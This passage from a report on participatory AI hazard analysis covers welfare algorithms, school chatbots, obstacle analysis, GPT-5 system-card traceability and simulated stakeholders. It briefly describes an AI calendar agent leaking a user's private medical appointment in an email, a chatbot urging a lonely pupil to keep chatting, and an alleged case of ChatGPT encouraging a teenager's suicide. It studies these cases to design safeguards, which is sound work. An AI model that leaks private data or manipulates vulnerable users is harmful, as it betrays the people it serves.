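An interview and an internal document supplied the facts that make the complaint ineffective. An analyst with access to both could have written much of the scenario without a workshop. The outsiders contributed by doubting the right things, including whether a complaint would achieve anything. Such doubts matter more when the documents are secret. Here, the city cooperated and the researchers could read the assessment.

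The scenario is hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues do not report that anyone lost benefits this way, and they found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. Judging by one of their interview questions, they did find an acknowledgment in the assessment that "proper tools" for evaluating and auditing Avola were lacking, but the city deployed the system anyway.

### The ombudsman's objection

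One ombudsman researcher said the office's work is about "the human interest", and that looking at systems is "a completely different way of thinking". The other observed that the line between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. De Troya and colleagues agree, and conclude that such maps are unlikely to address the concerns of affected citizens.

The ombudsman's staff made a useful contribution even though they added the fewest boxes. One of them supplied the out-of-date record with which the scenario begins. Because they think in terms of cases, an analyst could ask them for three complaints that went badly and find out, for each one, who decided, what that person knew, and what the citizen did next. The analyst would then draw the diagram, turn it back into a story, and ask the staff whether that story could happen.

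Stakeholders' knowledge may also be more useful at the start of the analysis than in the second step, where the study used it. Someone who mediates disputes knows that a tenant can lose her home if a benefit arrives three months late, even if the city eventually corrects every error. If the list of losses includes only wrongful denial, a slow correction will be counted as a success.

### Limits of the Dutch study

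No developers, caseworkers or benefit claimants took part. De Troya and colleagues were mainly interested in the register, so they left out the developers. They chose ombudsmen and civil society organisations partly because people who have suffered an injustice often need expert help to seek redress. That is reasonable, but ombudsmen hear from people who complained, and neither group is likely to have a record of claimants who gave up after the first letter. The absence of caseworkers weakens the scenario most, because the scenario depends on how they treat Avola's recommendations.

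The paper has no limitations section, although the researchers concede in the discussion that STPA imposes a particular view of the world and that choosing what to put on a map is political. They drafted the map, merged the annotations and wrote the scenarios, so their own expectations could have influenced each stage. They claim to have validated their mapping method, but with six mappers and no comparison group, they have shown only that it is feasible and raises good questions.

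In a stronger test, two teams of analysts would receive the same register entry, documents and interviews, but only one team would receive the annotated maps. Caseworkers and claimants who had seen neither analysis could then say which scenarios they recognised.

### Communities that draw causes

People who find a chart of authority strange may find it easier to explain causes and effects. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, proposed that communities draw causal loops before developers decide what a model should predict. System dynamics, which dates from the 1950s, uses diagrams and computer simulation to study feedback loops. In the community-based version, participants learn to build system dynamics models themselves so they can keep using the method after the project ends.

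Martin and colleagues' leading example is an American program that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. Its designers assumed that sicker people had spent more on health care. Black patients had often spent less because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated their needs. Martin and colleagues think that Black participants with experience of the health system would probably have exposed the assumption. This is plausible, but the paper proposes a method and doesn't report a trial of it.

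The diagrams resemble the causal maps described earlier, with signs on the arrows. A second kind of diagram adds quantities that build up or drain away, such as the number of borrowers, and the rates at which they change. A simulation based on it can run in years, whereas the steps of a fuzzy cognitive map do not correspond to years.

*Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that focused on racial bias in software that helps to diagnose disease. The trial ran from September 2019 to January 2020 and grew out of a workshop for 70 people at the Data for Black Lives conference. Eight participants then joined at least one of four monthly video calls, with two to six on each, and three organisers built the model between calls.

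The organisers began with the software's accuracy, but on the first call participants replaced this with the share of people with a condition who receive effective treatment. Participants also argued that a missed illness and a false alarm cause different harm, and that people remember deaths for longer than successes. The organisers included both ideas in the model, in which patients' trust depends on what they remember.

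In the simulation, screening 15 per cent more people raised the share of Black Americans treated by only about 2 per cent over 20 years. The software also looked more accurate for Black patients than for white ones, although the organisers had set its true accuracy lower for Black patients. This happened because the developer discovers a missed illness only if the patient comes back. In an invented example, the software screens 100 sick people in each of two groups and finds 80 in the first and 70 in the second. In the first group, 18 of the 20 missed patients return with worse symptoms, so the software seems to have found 80 of 98, or 82 per cent. In the second, distrust keeps most of the 30 missed patients away and only nine return, so the software seems to have found 70 of 79, or 89 per cent.

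In the simulation, extra data collection worked better when the developer continued until the average apparent accuracy of both groups was acceptable, rather than each group's own. Judging each group separately looks fairer, but with that rule the developer stopped collecting data too early for Black patients.

These results are hypotheses, since the organisers had to estimate some of the numbers, and Kuhlberg and colleagues warn that the outcome is sensitive to how they modelled trust. The trial also had few participants, and the organisers did not record their race. But the outsiders did change the question, which the Dutch participants had less opportunity to do because they began with a finished draft.

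Later work has moved away from affected communities. In *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026) held three workshops at Duke University Hospital, each with five to ten staff, to diagram why use of a score that predicts which patients will return to hospital was declining. Staff said that they rarely see whether a patient comes back, so they cannot tell whether the score helps. No patients took part, and the aim was to increase use of the tool, not to find hazards. The notation may be one obstacle to wider use of such diagrams. *SYMBIOSIS* (2025), a project to make these models easier to use through a shared collection and AI tools, attributes the exclusion of many stakeholders to specialised symbols and proprietary software.

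### What causes what, and who directs whom

One arrow in the diagnosis model runs from the software's apparent accuracy to the collection of more data. This link holds only if a developer checks the accuracy, can order new data and has a reason to do so. Kuhlberg and colleagues call this assumption "optimistic at best" and think developers are more likely to reach a fixed standard and leave the software alone until something better replaces it. A causal map has no way to show that the link depends on somebody acting. A control structure would include a box for the developer, with instructions going down and information coming back up, and an analyst would see that no information comes back about patients who stay away.

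The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) distinguishes control from influence. A pilot who declares an emergency causes air traffic controllers to respond, but has no authority over them. A causal map would have an arrow from the emergency to the response, whereas a control structure shows the pilot's call as information going up to the controllers, who then send instructions down. An arrow for an instruction shows only that there is a way to give it, not that anyone obeys it.

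The word "feedback" has a different meaning on each map, which can confuse people who use both. On a causal map it is a loop, such as loneliness that leads to more loneliness, while in a control structure it is information about what happened after an instruction. A system can have many causal loops but return no information to the people in charge, so a harm can grow without their knowing. Leveson (2003) combined the two approaches in an early analysis of a public water supply, adding system dynamics models to a description of its equipment, procedures and management.

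### Moving from the first map to the second

Community models can take a lot of time and still give nobody anything to do, as *Identifying leverage points to sustain community-engaged research infrastructure in academic systems*, a study outside AI, warns. A team can reduce this risk by asking three questions about every harmful link on its causal map: who could weaken it, by what action, and on what information? For the school chatbot, some of the answers might be these:

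| Harmful link | Who | Action | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening use causes sleep loss | Vendor | Close the chatbot at ten | The time, but not whether pupils move to another chatbot |
| Withdrawal from friends causes evening use | Form tutor | Invite the pupil to an evening club | None: friends see the withdrawal and the vendor sees the use |
| Evening use causes withdrawal from friends | Parent | Agree on evenings without the chatbot | What the parent notices at home |
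| Reliance causes uncaught wrong advice | Teacher | Set exercises in finding the chatbot's errors | How many planted errors pupils catch |

The second column should name somebody with the authority to act. A pupil's friends influence how she spends her evenings more than her tutor does, but nobody has made them responsible for her. The third column should give an action that the person could take on a particular day, so "raise awareness" is too vague.

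The team fills in the last column by working backwards from each action to the information it requires, as the *STPA Handbook* does with an aircraft's brakes. A control unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs a measurement of wheel speed to detect the skid. Similarly, somebody has to tell the form tutor which pupils are isolated so that she can invite them. The vendor could send her a list of heavy users, but that would sacrifice the pupils' privacy. A note from the lunch supervisor about who eats alone may be enough.

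The team then gives each person in the second column a box, places those with more authority higher, and draws actions as arrows pointing down and information as arrows pointing up. Where nobody can weaken a link, the school has to give someone that responsibility or treat the link as something it can't change. If someone can act but lacks information, the team has found missing feedback. Someone may also have the information but no duty to act, as when the vendor can see that a pupil is typing at three in the morning. Two people may also give conflicting instructions, as when a parent allows late use and the vendor blocks it.

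When a harm needs two conditions at once, the team asks the three questions about each. Links that still have no controller, such as pupils copying their friends, stay on the causal map, and the team adds the new actions to it too.

None of these studies tested the conversion as a whole, but the Dutch scenario suggests how it could help. The harmful link there runs from an old record to a wrong recommendation. The caseworker has the authority to break this link but does not know that the record is old. The applicant, who has no authority over the decision, knows where her partner lives. The city could show applicants the data that Avola will use and ask them to correct it before the caseworker decides.

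## How do vague and conflicting demands become requirements that can be checked?

A demand is checkable when two people who look at the same events would agree on whether the system met it. Few demands are checkable when first stated. Suppose the school nurse says that the chatbot "must never leave a child on her own with something like that". Everyone understands what she means, but two people could read the same conversation and disagree on whether the chatbot had left the child on her own.

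Governments face the same difficulty. In January 2026, England's Department for Education updated its safety standards for AI products in schools, *Generative AI* (2026), which now have sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. A summary by the law firm Stone King, *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, links the section on emotional and social development to the risks that children become dependent on AI and that it replaces real relationships. In a speech about the update, *Education secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the education secretary said the standards make sure AI tools direct pupils to human support when they need it. A developer still has to decide which messages show that need, how quickly the tool must respond, and what it should do when no one is available.

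### Refining one concern

An analyst can begin with the nurse's sentence and fill in five parts:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | The chatbot |
| Condition | A pupil's message suggests that she has taken an overdose, at any hour |
| Unacceptable outcome | The reply does not tell her how to get emergency help |
| Measure | The share of test messages, written by doctors and pupils, to which the first reply gives the emergency number |
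| Threshold | At least 999 in 1,000 |

Together they make a specification, because they concern only what a pupil types and what the chatbot answers. The nurse requires that help reach the pupil, which also depends on domain assumptions. The pupil has to read the reply, have a phone within reach and be willing to ring. The test messages have to resemble what a frightened sixteen-year-old would type. The analyst should write down each assumption with the name of somebody who could find out whether it is true.

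The threshold determines how much testing the vendor has to do. A chatbot that fails on one message in 50 would still pass a test of 100 messages without a failure about 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). To be 95 per cent confident that the chatbot fails less than once in 1,000 messages, the vendor needs about 3,000 messages without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A vendor that can't collect that many realistic messages should say so, instead of keeping a threshold it will never check.

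### Asking what would obstruct a goal

The computer scientists Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier developed a more systematic way to find the missing assumptions. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), they explain that first drafts of requirements tend to be too ideal, because people describe a world in which everyone behaves as expected.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier's method starts with a goal, an objective that software, people and devices should achieve together. The analyst asks how they could achieve it and splits the goal into smaller ones until a single person or program can be responsible for each. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call one of these smaller goals a requirement if software is responsible for it (Zave and Jackson would call it a specification), and an assumption if someone or something outside the software is. They warn that assumptions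 cannot, in general, be enforced.

The analyst then looks for obstacles. If G is the goal and Dom is what the team knows about the domain, an obstacle O has to meet two conditions:

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

{O, Dom} ⊭ false

The first means that the goal fails if the obstacle occurs. The second means that the obstacle is consistent with what the team knows, so nobody wastes time on impossible events. A list of obstacles is complete if the goal is certain to hold when none of them occurs:

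{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

One of their examples resembles the A320 accident described earlier. Reverse thrust should be available whenever the plane is moving along the runway. The software enables it when the wheels are turning, which assumes that a moving plane's wheels turn. They will not turn if they are still retracted, if something blocks them, or if the plane is aquaplaning on a wet runway. These three obstacles are a complete list only if the team knows that nothing else can stop the wheels from turning. Completeness is therefore relative to what the team knows, and the team cannot use the logic to discover a fact that nobody has mentioned.

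The team chooses a response to each serious obstacle. It can prevent the obstacle, make it rarer, give the task to someone else, or pursue the higher goal in another way. It can also weaken the goal, limit the damage, or plan how to recover afterwards. Doing nothing is acceptable if the consequences are minor.

Probabilities can help the team to choose. van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, uses a standard under which ambulances must arrive within 14 minutes in at least 95 per cent of cases. In his example, a dispatcher allocates an ambulance in 98 per cent of cases, the crew sets out in about 99 per cent of those, and it then arrives in time in 95.7 per cent. Every step is above 95 per cent, but

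0.98 × 0.99 × 0.957 ≈ 0.928

so the system as a whole misses the standard. No single obstacle in the example is enough to cause this, although some pairs are.

The 2000 paper mainly tests obstacle analysis on London's ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice in late 1992. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry and derived obstacles to them. Their list covered the problems that had occurred and many others that could have. Because they had already read about the failures, the test shows that the method can describe such problems but not that it would have predicted them.

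### Breaking the loop at the school

To break the loop between withdrawal and evening use on its causal map, the school could set the goal that a pupil who has withdrawn from her friends is seeing at least one of them again within six weeks. For that to happen, somebody has to notice, somebody has to offer her company, the chatbot must not hold her back, and she has to accept. Each of these can fail:

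| Obstacle | Response | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices that she is alone | The lunch supervisor tells the form tutor about any pupil who eats alone for five school days running | School |
| The tutor has no time to follow it up | Every tutor has one free hour a week for this | School |
| The pupil turns down the evening club | Within a week, the tutor offers something that the pupil has helped to choose | School |
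| The chatbot urges her to stay when she says goodnight | Its reply to a goodbye contains no question and no invitation to continue | Vendor |
| She moves to another company's chatbot | The tutor asks her about it, but nobody can forbid it | Nobody, so it stays a domain assumption |

The vendor can implement its rule in an afternoon and pass every test of it while the girl still eats alone. Most of what would help her is the school's responsibility. Hospitals have similar responsibilities. Several of the examples that the University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* gives for an AI-based infusion pump concern staff training. For instance, clinicians have to keep their core skills so that they can take over when the pump fails.

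New requirements have obstacles too. A pupil who learns that the supervisor is counting may start eating in the toilets, and another may simply like to read at lunch. The team repeats the analysis until it can accept the obstacles that remain.

### A calendar agent from values to proof

Some requirements are precise enough for a computer to check. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an AI agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues.

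Doshi and colleagues adapt the first steps of STPA, from stakeholders' values to losses and the behaviour that could cause them, and then decide which losses are important enough to address. Two chains run from a value to a specification:

| Step | Privacy | Timely communication |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | The user | The other people at the meeting |
| Loss | Private information leaks | They hear about a change too late |
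| Requirement | Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly notifies everyone else at the meeting of any change |
| Specification | Event details are private to people not attending; information derived from them is at least as private; no email may contain data private to its recipient | Each change to an event is directly followed by one email to every attendee |

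The privacy specification restricts where information may flow, and the communication specification restricts the order of actions. The latter replaces "promptly" with "directly followed by", which a program can check. This loses part of the original demand, because the agent can do exactly what the specification requires and an attendee who never opens her email will still hear nothing.

Taken literally, the privacy rule would also forbid the agent from suggesting three o'clock, because it found that time by looking at private appointments, so somebody has to decide that the agent may disclose free times.

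Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of enforcement. A blocklist stops forbidden actions, such as sending private data by email. A mustlist requires others, such as sending the emails after a change. An allowlist lets safe actions proceed without asking the user. The fourth kind asks her to confirm the remaining doubtful or high-stakes actions. A separate program would intercept each action before the agent carries it out, so safety would not depend on whether the agent follows the rules. That program needs labels showing, for instance, whether an event's title is private. Doshi and colleagues want the tools to supply these labels through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

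They tested the design in Alloy, a modelling language based on logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length for one that breaks a rule. Without the safeguards, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email. With the safeguards, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants.

Up to that length, this is stronger evidence than any number of successful trial runs, because the analyser checks every sequence. But the proof is about a model, and it assumes that the labels are right and that the real tools behave like the modelled ones. The program that would intercept actions and a trial on real tools were still only planned.

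Alloy also cannot find a loss that nobody listed. Doshi and colleagues mention that such an agent might move high-priority meetings or delete critical events, but neither of the two specifications prevents this. The agent could move a board meeting to midnight, email every member at once, and still satisfy both. A person has to find the missing requirement by asking what else the board values.

Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to state precise requirements for a general-purpose agent. The school could still use the method for parts of its chatbot. For example, a program can block any message that names the nurse outside her timetable, though no program can block every unkind reply.

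### When stakeholders disagree

Ten pupils rate, from 1 to 10, how much it would hurt them if the chatbot gave cheerful tips about "clean eating". Nine answer 1 and the tenth, who is recovering from an eating disorder, answers 10, so the mean is 1.9. If all ten give needless referrals a 3 and the school ranks problems by their mean rating, it will deal with the referrals first.

Averaging is quick and works well for estimates. When ten engineers guess how often a filter misses slang, they are all guessing the same number, so their errors partly cancel. The tenth pupil, however, is reporting what would happen to her, which the other nine know nothing about, so her answer shouldn't be averaged away as if it were an error.

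Voting gives everyone an equal say, and people may accept a result they opposed if the vote was fair. It suits questions that affect everyone similarly, such as whether the chatbot should close at ten or eleven. On clean eating, voting would fail in the same way as the vendor's majority rule for raters.

A minimum protection is a level of safety that no majority can trade away. The school might decide that the chatbot never gives a pupil a calorie target. This protects the tenth pupil whatever the others think, but it also stops a healthy swimmer from getting help with her meals. If a score of 10 were enough to create such a rule, people would learn to answer 10. The school should therefore reserve these protections for particular kinds of harm, such as death or lasting injury, and ask anyone who requests one to give a reason.

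Negotiation can produce an option that nobody had proposed. Van Lamsweerde and Letier treat a conflict as a set of goals that become inconsistent under a particular condition, so a team can begin by looking for that condition. Suppose a father wants to know that his daughter is safe, and she wants her conversations with a chatbot kept private. These goals conflict only when she tells the chatbot something that suggests she is in danger, so they need to agree only on what happens then. She might accept an alert, without a transcript, to one adult she has chosen.

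The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* goes further and argues that values conflict only through the practices that embody them, so the natural remedy is to redesign those practices. That seems too optimistic here, because even the best alert reveals to an adult something the girl wanted to keep to herself. Negotiation also takes time and favours confident speakers, and a pupil facing her head teacher has little to bargain with.

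Recording dissent takes almost no effort. The school writes down who objected, why, and what evidence would reopen the decision. If a pupil is later hurt in the way the objector described, nobody can claim that the harm was unforeseeable. But the record doesn't protect anyone before then, and a school could use it to make ignoring objectors look respectable.

These methods mostly complement each other. The school can set minimum protections for the gravest harms, negotiate where the goals conflict only sometimes, and vote on what remains. It should use averaging only for estimates, and always record dissent.

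### When a safeguard causes another harm

Chantler-Hicks reported in *Schools Week* that, under England's new standards, AI tools in schools should look for signs of distress and flag concerning behaviour to safeguarding leads, the staff responsible for protecting children. This could save lives, but it could also teach pupils that the chatbot reports on them.

Flagging could make help more likely for pupils who confide in the chatbot, yet reduce the total number who get help if it deters others from confiding. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 pupils a year tell the chatbot they are in danger. Without flagging, its advice leads half of them, or ten, to get help. With flagging, 80% of those who confide get help, which is 16 if all 20 still do. But if eight stop confiding and get no help elsewhere, an average of only 9.6 of the remaining 12 get help, slightly fewer than without flagging.

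The team can check for this before launch. When it adds the safeguard to the causal map, it also checks whether the safeguard obstructs any requirement it has already written. Here the safeguard obstructs any requirement that depends on pupils confiding in the chatbot. The school should then ask pupils in an anonymous survey whether they would still confide in it, and measure the two harms separately. The number of flags alone would be misleading, because it falls both when fewer pupils are in danger and when fewer of them talk. The calendar agent has a similar problem, since people who receive too many confirmation requests start approving them without reading them.

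### Tracing claims back to requirements

Traceability is a recorded link from a stakeholder's concern to a requirement, a safeguard and the evidence for that safeguard. It lets the nurse find out what happened to her concern, and it shows an engineer who wants to delete an inconvenient filter whom that filter protects.

Companies rarely publish this record, so Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues tried to reconstruct one for GPT-5 in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (2026). They worked from the model's system card, a 60-page document published in August 2025 in which OpenAI describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Two annotators picked out the card's claims about what the system could or could not do and which threats OpenAI had mitigated. They then worked out what requirement each claim would help to satisfy, and agreed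 on the results with a third expert. They found 74 claims and traced them to 22 requirements that the card implies but does not state.

Of the 74 claims, 29 support the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no chemical or biological capability, while only one supports "GPT-5 shall be fair". Khuu and colleagues' diagram for the fairness requirement has three boxes: the conclusion that GPT-5 is fair, the strategy of testing for bias, and the result on a benchmark called BBQ. The card does not define fairness, so a reader cannot judge whether BBQ measures it.

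The requirement closest to the school's worries is about emotional dependency. It commits OpenAI to "ongoing research and evaluation" of conversations that may show unhealthy attachment or distress. This describes future work, not how the system must behave, and Khuu and colleagues found no evidence in the card to support it. They note that the card was OpenAI's last before a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life.

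Diagrams also show which parts of an argument depend on others. Half of the evidence about chemical and biological risk concerns safeguards around the model, so if those safeguards failed, much of the argument would be weakened. Seven claims support the same eight requirements, so an error in one claim would weaken all eight requirements.

A count of claims is a poor measure of safety, though, since one good trial can be worth more than 20 weak ones. The requirements are also the researchers' inferences. One says that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", which is an odd safety requirement because OpenAI monitors self-improvement as a danger. Khuu and colleagues did not interview the people who wrote the card, but they suggest doing so. OpenAI may also have evidence that it did not publish.

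A vendor that keeps the record from the start can list, without guessing, the concerns that led to no requirement, the requirements with no evidence, and the safeguards that nobody can explain. Links between comments and requirements are usually less specific than a full trace. For the English standards, Davies (2026) writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the updates reflect what students said in a consultation, whereas a full trace would let a student find the sentence that her comment had changed.

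### Returning the requirements to the people who raised them

A chatbot can fully meet a specification that doesn't match what a nurse meant. The University of York recommends interviews and simulations with stakeholders as one way to check requirements. It considers these insufficient on their own, and recommends then getting the stakeholders' feedback on a prototype.

Few people can spot a gap in a formal sentence, so the analyst should show people specific cases. The analyst shows the nurse a message that a pupil sent at one o'clock on a Saturday morning, along with the chatbot's reply. The analyst then asks whether she can think of a case in which the chatbot follows the rule and she would still be afraid, or one in which it breaks the rule and she would not mind.

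She might answer the first by describing a pupil who receives the emergency number and writes "I don't want to", after which the chatbot cheerfully changes the subject. The rule covers only the first reply, so the team needs another requirement. She might answer the second by describing a pupil who is writing a story about an overdose for her English class. Leaving out the number would harm nobody in that case, but the team may decide to keep the rule because an unneeded phone number is a minor nuisance.

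This also exposes wording that nobody can check. One of the University of York's own examples says the infusion pump "shall avoid alert fatigue or overload". A ward could refine it by asking nurses how many alarms they can attend to in a shift and then counting the alarms they ignore. Approval is weaker evidence than an objection, because tired or deferential people approve of most things. The analyst should also go back to anyone who dissented, since rewording can drop a minority's point even when the team meant to keep it.

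### What resists a threshold

A school's chatbot can give a pupil the right phone number and still humiliate her. To protect pupils' dignity, the school can forbid particular acts, such as joking about a pupil's body or claiming to be hurt when she leaves. Testers can check these rules, but a chatbot that obeys all of them may still be cold or patronising. A requirement that at most 2 per cent of replies be undignified would be absurd, and raters would not agree on which replies to count.

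For the rest, the school can compare options. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes goals that a system either meets or fails from "soft goals", which it can meet only by degree and which help people choose between designs. Pupils who cannot define dignity can read two versions of the same referral and explain which they would rather receive. Worked examples help for a similar reason. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, part of a project with the Department for Education, invites people to illustrate the English standards with imagined scenarios, because "we need to understand what these standards mean in practice".

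Gradual dependence poses a different problem because it does not begin on a particular evening. Suppose a pupil's chatbot use grows by 3 per cent a week, and the school has set an alarm for any weekly rise above 10 per cent. The alarm would never sound, even though after a school year of 39 weeks she would be using the chatbot more than three times as much as in September (1.03³⁹ ≈ 3.2). Comparing each week with September instead of the week before would reveal the change by the spring.

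Even a threefold rise does not prove dependence, as the pupil may be revising for exams. It is a reason to ask her about it rather than a breach of a limit. The chatbot could show her the figure, without revealing it to anyone else, and ask whether she is happy with it. Her answer may change as she gets older, and so may the evidence. According to Stone King, the Department for Education expects that it may have to extend or modify its standards as research accumulates, so a requirement of this kind should include a review date.

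## Can language models stand in for stakeholders or analysts?

Interviews, workshops and hazard analyses take weeks of people's time, and a language model can produce something that looks like the results in minutes. How far a team can rely on the output depends on the task. The team may ask for a list of stakeholders and harms, or for answers in the role of a particular stakeholder. It may also supply interview transcripts and ask for the causal claims in them, or have the model fill in the tables of a hazard analysis. The uses differ most in how a person can check the output:

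| Use | What the model has to work from | How to check the output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting stakeholders and harms | A description of the system | Judge whether each suggestion is relevant |
| Simulating a stakeholder | The same description, and a role | Ask a real person in that role |
| Extracting causal claims | A transcript | Read the sentence behind each claim |
| Carrying out a step of hazard analysis | The description and the results of earlier steps | Compare the output with how the system and the people around it really work |

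### Asking a model for harms

In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. For each of five AI systems, including one for hiring and one for diagnosing disease, their program made a grid of stakeholders and 16 kinds of faulty behaviour. Each cell held a short story that put the reader in the stakeholder's place and ended mid-sentence with "you may be harmed because". Three online workers completed each story, and GPT-3 completed it three times.

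The researchers judged only 7 per cent of the 4,113 answers to be nonsense or not harms. For the diagnostic system, the workers named an average of 8.2 kinds of harm per stakeholder and GPT-3 named 7.7. Together they covered 11, so each missed about three kinds that the other named. The workers gave more examples of legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotyping, while GPT-3 gave more of poor service and lost opportunities.

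The combined list contained twice as many answers as either source alone, so part of its advantage may have come from quantity. The workers were also guessing, since only about 15 per cent of those who answered a question about past harm believed that an AI system had ever harmed them. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-3 could match people imagining harms, which is easier than matching people who have suffered them.

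Like FMEA, AHA! starts from things that go wrong, so it can miss harm from a system's intended use, as Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge.

Nine professionals in responsible AI then reviewed the results. All of them found harms that made sense and that they thought they would have missed, and one said they had forgotten content moderators, whose work is stressful. They disagreed about when a team should see such a list. Some wanted to give it to untrained developers as a starting point, while others wanted developers to think for themselves first, because they might otherwise copy the answers into an assessment form.

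### A network of simulated stakeholders

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, went further and had language models play the stakeholders of a companion chatbot. The method starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. A model playing each role names others who influence the chatbot or are affected by it, those roles name more, and so on, as in snowball sampling. The software merges similar roles and links each role to those it named. The simulated stakeholders then list risks in several rounds, and each receives the lists of the roles that link to it.

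Finally, the software ranks the risks by the network position of the stakeholders who raised them. One ranking favours stakeholders with high betweenness, meaning they lie on many of the shortest paths between others. A parent, for example, may connect a cluster of family roles with a cluster of educational ones. A network with tight clusters and a few links between them is called a small world.

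Zhou and colleagues compared this with a single model asked to list risks as an expert would, and with simulated stakeholders without such a network. Their benchmark was 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had thought of in the workshops run by Govers and colleagues. Five AI ethics specialists rated risks for novelty and other qualities such as plausibility and severity. In the table below, scores run from 1 to 5, and the last three rows use the betweenness ranking.

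| Method | Novelty | Other qualities combined |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Simulated stakeholders, no designed network | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| Small world, five fixed roles | 2.36 | 3.19 |
| Random network, roles added by snowballing | 3.22 | 3.78 |
| Small world, roles added by snowballing | 3.48 | 3.99 |

Most of the gain came from the longer list of stakeholders, not the network named in the paper's title. With only five roles, the small-world network scored barely higher on novelty than a single model. Adding roles raised the score by 1.12, whereas replacing random links with a small-world network raised it by 0.26. A school that wanted to copy the method could ignore the network and concentrate on which stakeholders to include.

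The scores also leave out any risk that a simulated stakeholder raised but no practitioner had thought of, although finding such risks is the purpose of the method. Zhou and colleagues matched the software's output to the practitioners' 244 risks and evaluated only the 108 that had a match. For the other 136 (56 per cent), they found no match in the output of any version of the software, but they may have missed some because they checked only the five most similar outputs for each risk.

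### What a simulated pupil cannot know

The main objection to simulated stakeholders is that a model can only reproduce what people have already written, so its output cannot include experiences that nobody has recorded. In the network study, for example, the simulated parent produced a warning that users may come to rely on the chatbot too much. The warning earned the highest possible novelty score, but Zhou and colleagues concede that earlier research had already documented this harm.

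But a team may not have thought of something that is already widely known. At the school, a model playing a pupil would probably generate the point that teenagers dislike being seen outside the nurse's door, because many people have written about this kind of embarrassment. This would help the vendor's engineers, who had not thought of it. However, the model could not supply the nurse's hours unless somebody had put them in the prompt. It could also claim that three pupils in ten follow referrals, but that figure would not be evidence about this school.

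The objection therefore holds for local facts and for experiences too recent for anyone to have described, such as growing up confiding in a chatbot from the age of eleven. It is weaker for common experiences that the team has never read about.

Models can be unreliable even about information that people have written down. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked models to identify confounders, which are factors that distort the apparent link between a cause and its effect. They used a trial of heart drugs for which experts had published lists of confounders, and the models' training data included text about those lists. The models labelled the experts' choices as confounders only slightly more often than other variables, and their answers changed with the order of the multiple-choice options. Newer models may do better, but a team should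 still check a simulated stakeholder's claims about causes with a real stakeholder.

Simulation can also produce what Zhou and colleagues call "algorithmic caricatures" of marginalised groups. A model playing a girl with an eating disorder might generate a textbook patient, and a team that found her convincing could stop looking for a real one. Simulation also doesn't satisfy the argument from legitimacy, because it gives no say to the people who will bear the risk. Zhou and colleagues write that teams must not give auditors or regulators simulated output in place of evidence from real stakeholders.

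### The case for simulating before asking

Those who favour simulation reply that it can widen a team's list before the team approaches real people. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 11 teams totalling 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds. Five teams read a report of risks identified in the practitioners' workshops, and six read a report of risks generated by the simulated network. All then used a Futures Wheel to work out further consequences.

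Teams with the simulated list produced 21.1 risks on average, against 15.6 for the others. Both groups placed 5.2 risks in the first ring, so the whole difference was in the later consequences. Teams with the list placed 8.7 risks in the second ring and 7.2 in the third, while the others placed 5.2 in each. This is encouraging because people find indirect effects the hardest to imagine.

But the experiment had only 11 teams, and Zhou and colleagues call the differences significant without reporting a statistical test. They counted and classified the teams' risks but did not rate how plausible they were. Teams given the simulated list named 3.5 failures of the system on average, and the other teams named none. This difference may partly reflect what the teams had just read, since the simulated list mentioned overload and missed crises. No team worked without a list or with one from affected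 people. The experiment suggests that simulated stakeholders can prompt people better than AI practitioners do, but it doesn't show that they can replace stakeholders.

Showing participants a list of risks early can steer their answers, so a school should use the simulated list mainly to decide whom to invite. For instance, if the simulated network keeps generating serious risks in the role of a "clinical pharmacist", the school should talk to a real pharmacist.

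A fair test of the objection would use a system launched after the model's training ended, so that the model could not have learned from reports about it. One team would list possible harms using simulated stakeholders, and another would do so by interviewing real users and affected people. Both would seal their lists before launch. A year later, judges who did not know which team wrote which list would compare both lists with the harms that had occurred.

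If the simulated list contained nearly all the serious harms, early interviews would be needed mainly for local facts and legitimacy. The objection would hold for the most important harms if interviews had revealed serious ones missing from the simulated list. Some harms might appear on neither list, and estimating their number is a separate problem.

### Extracting causal claims from transcripts

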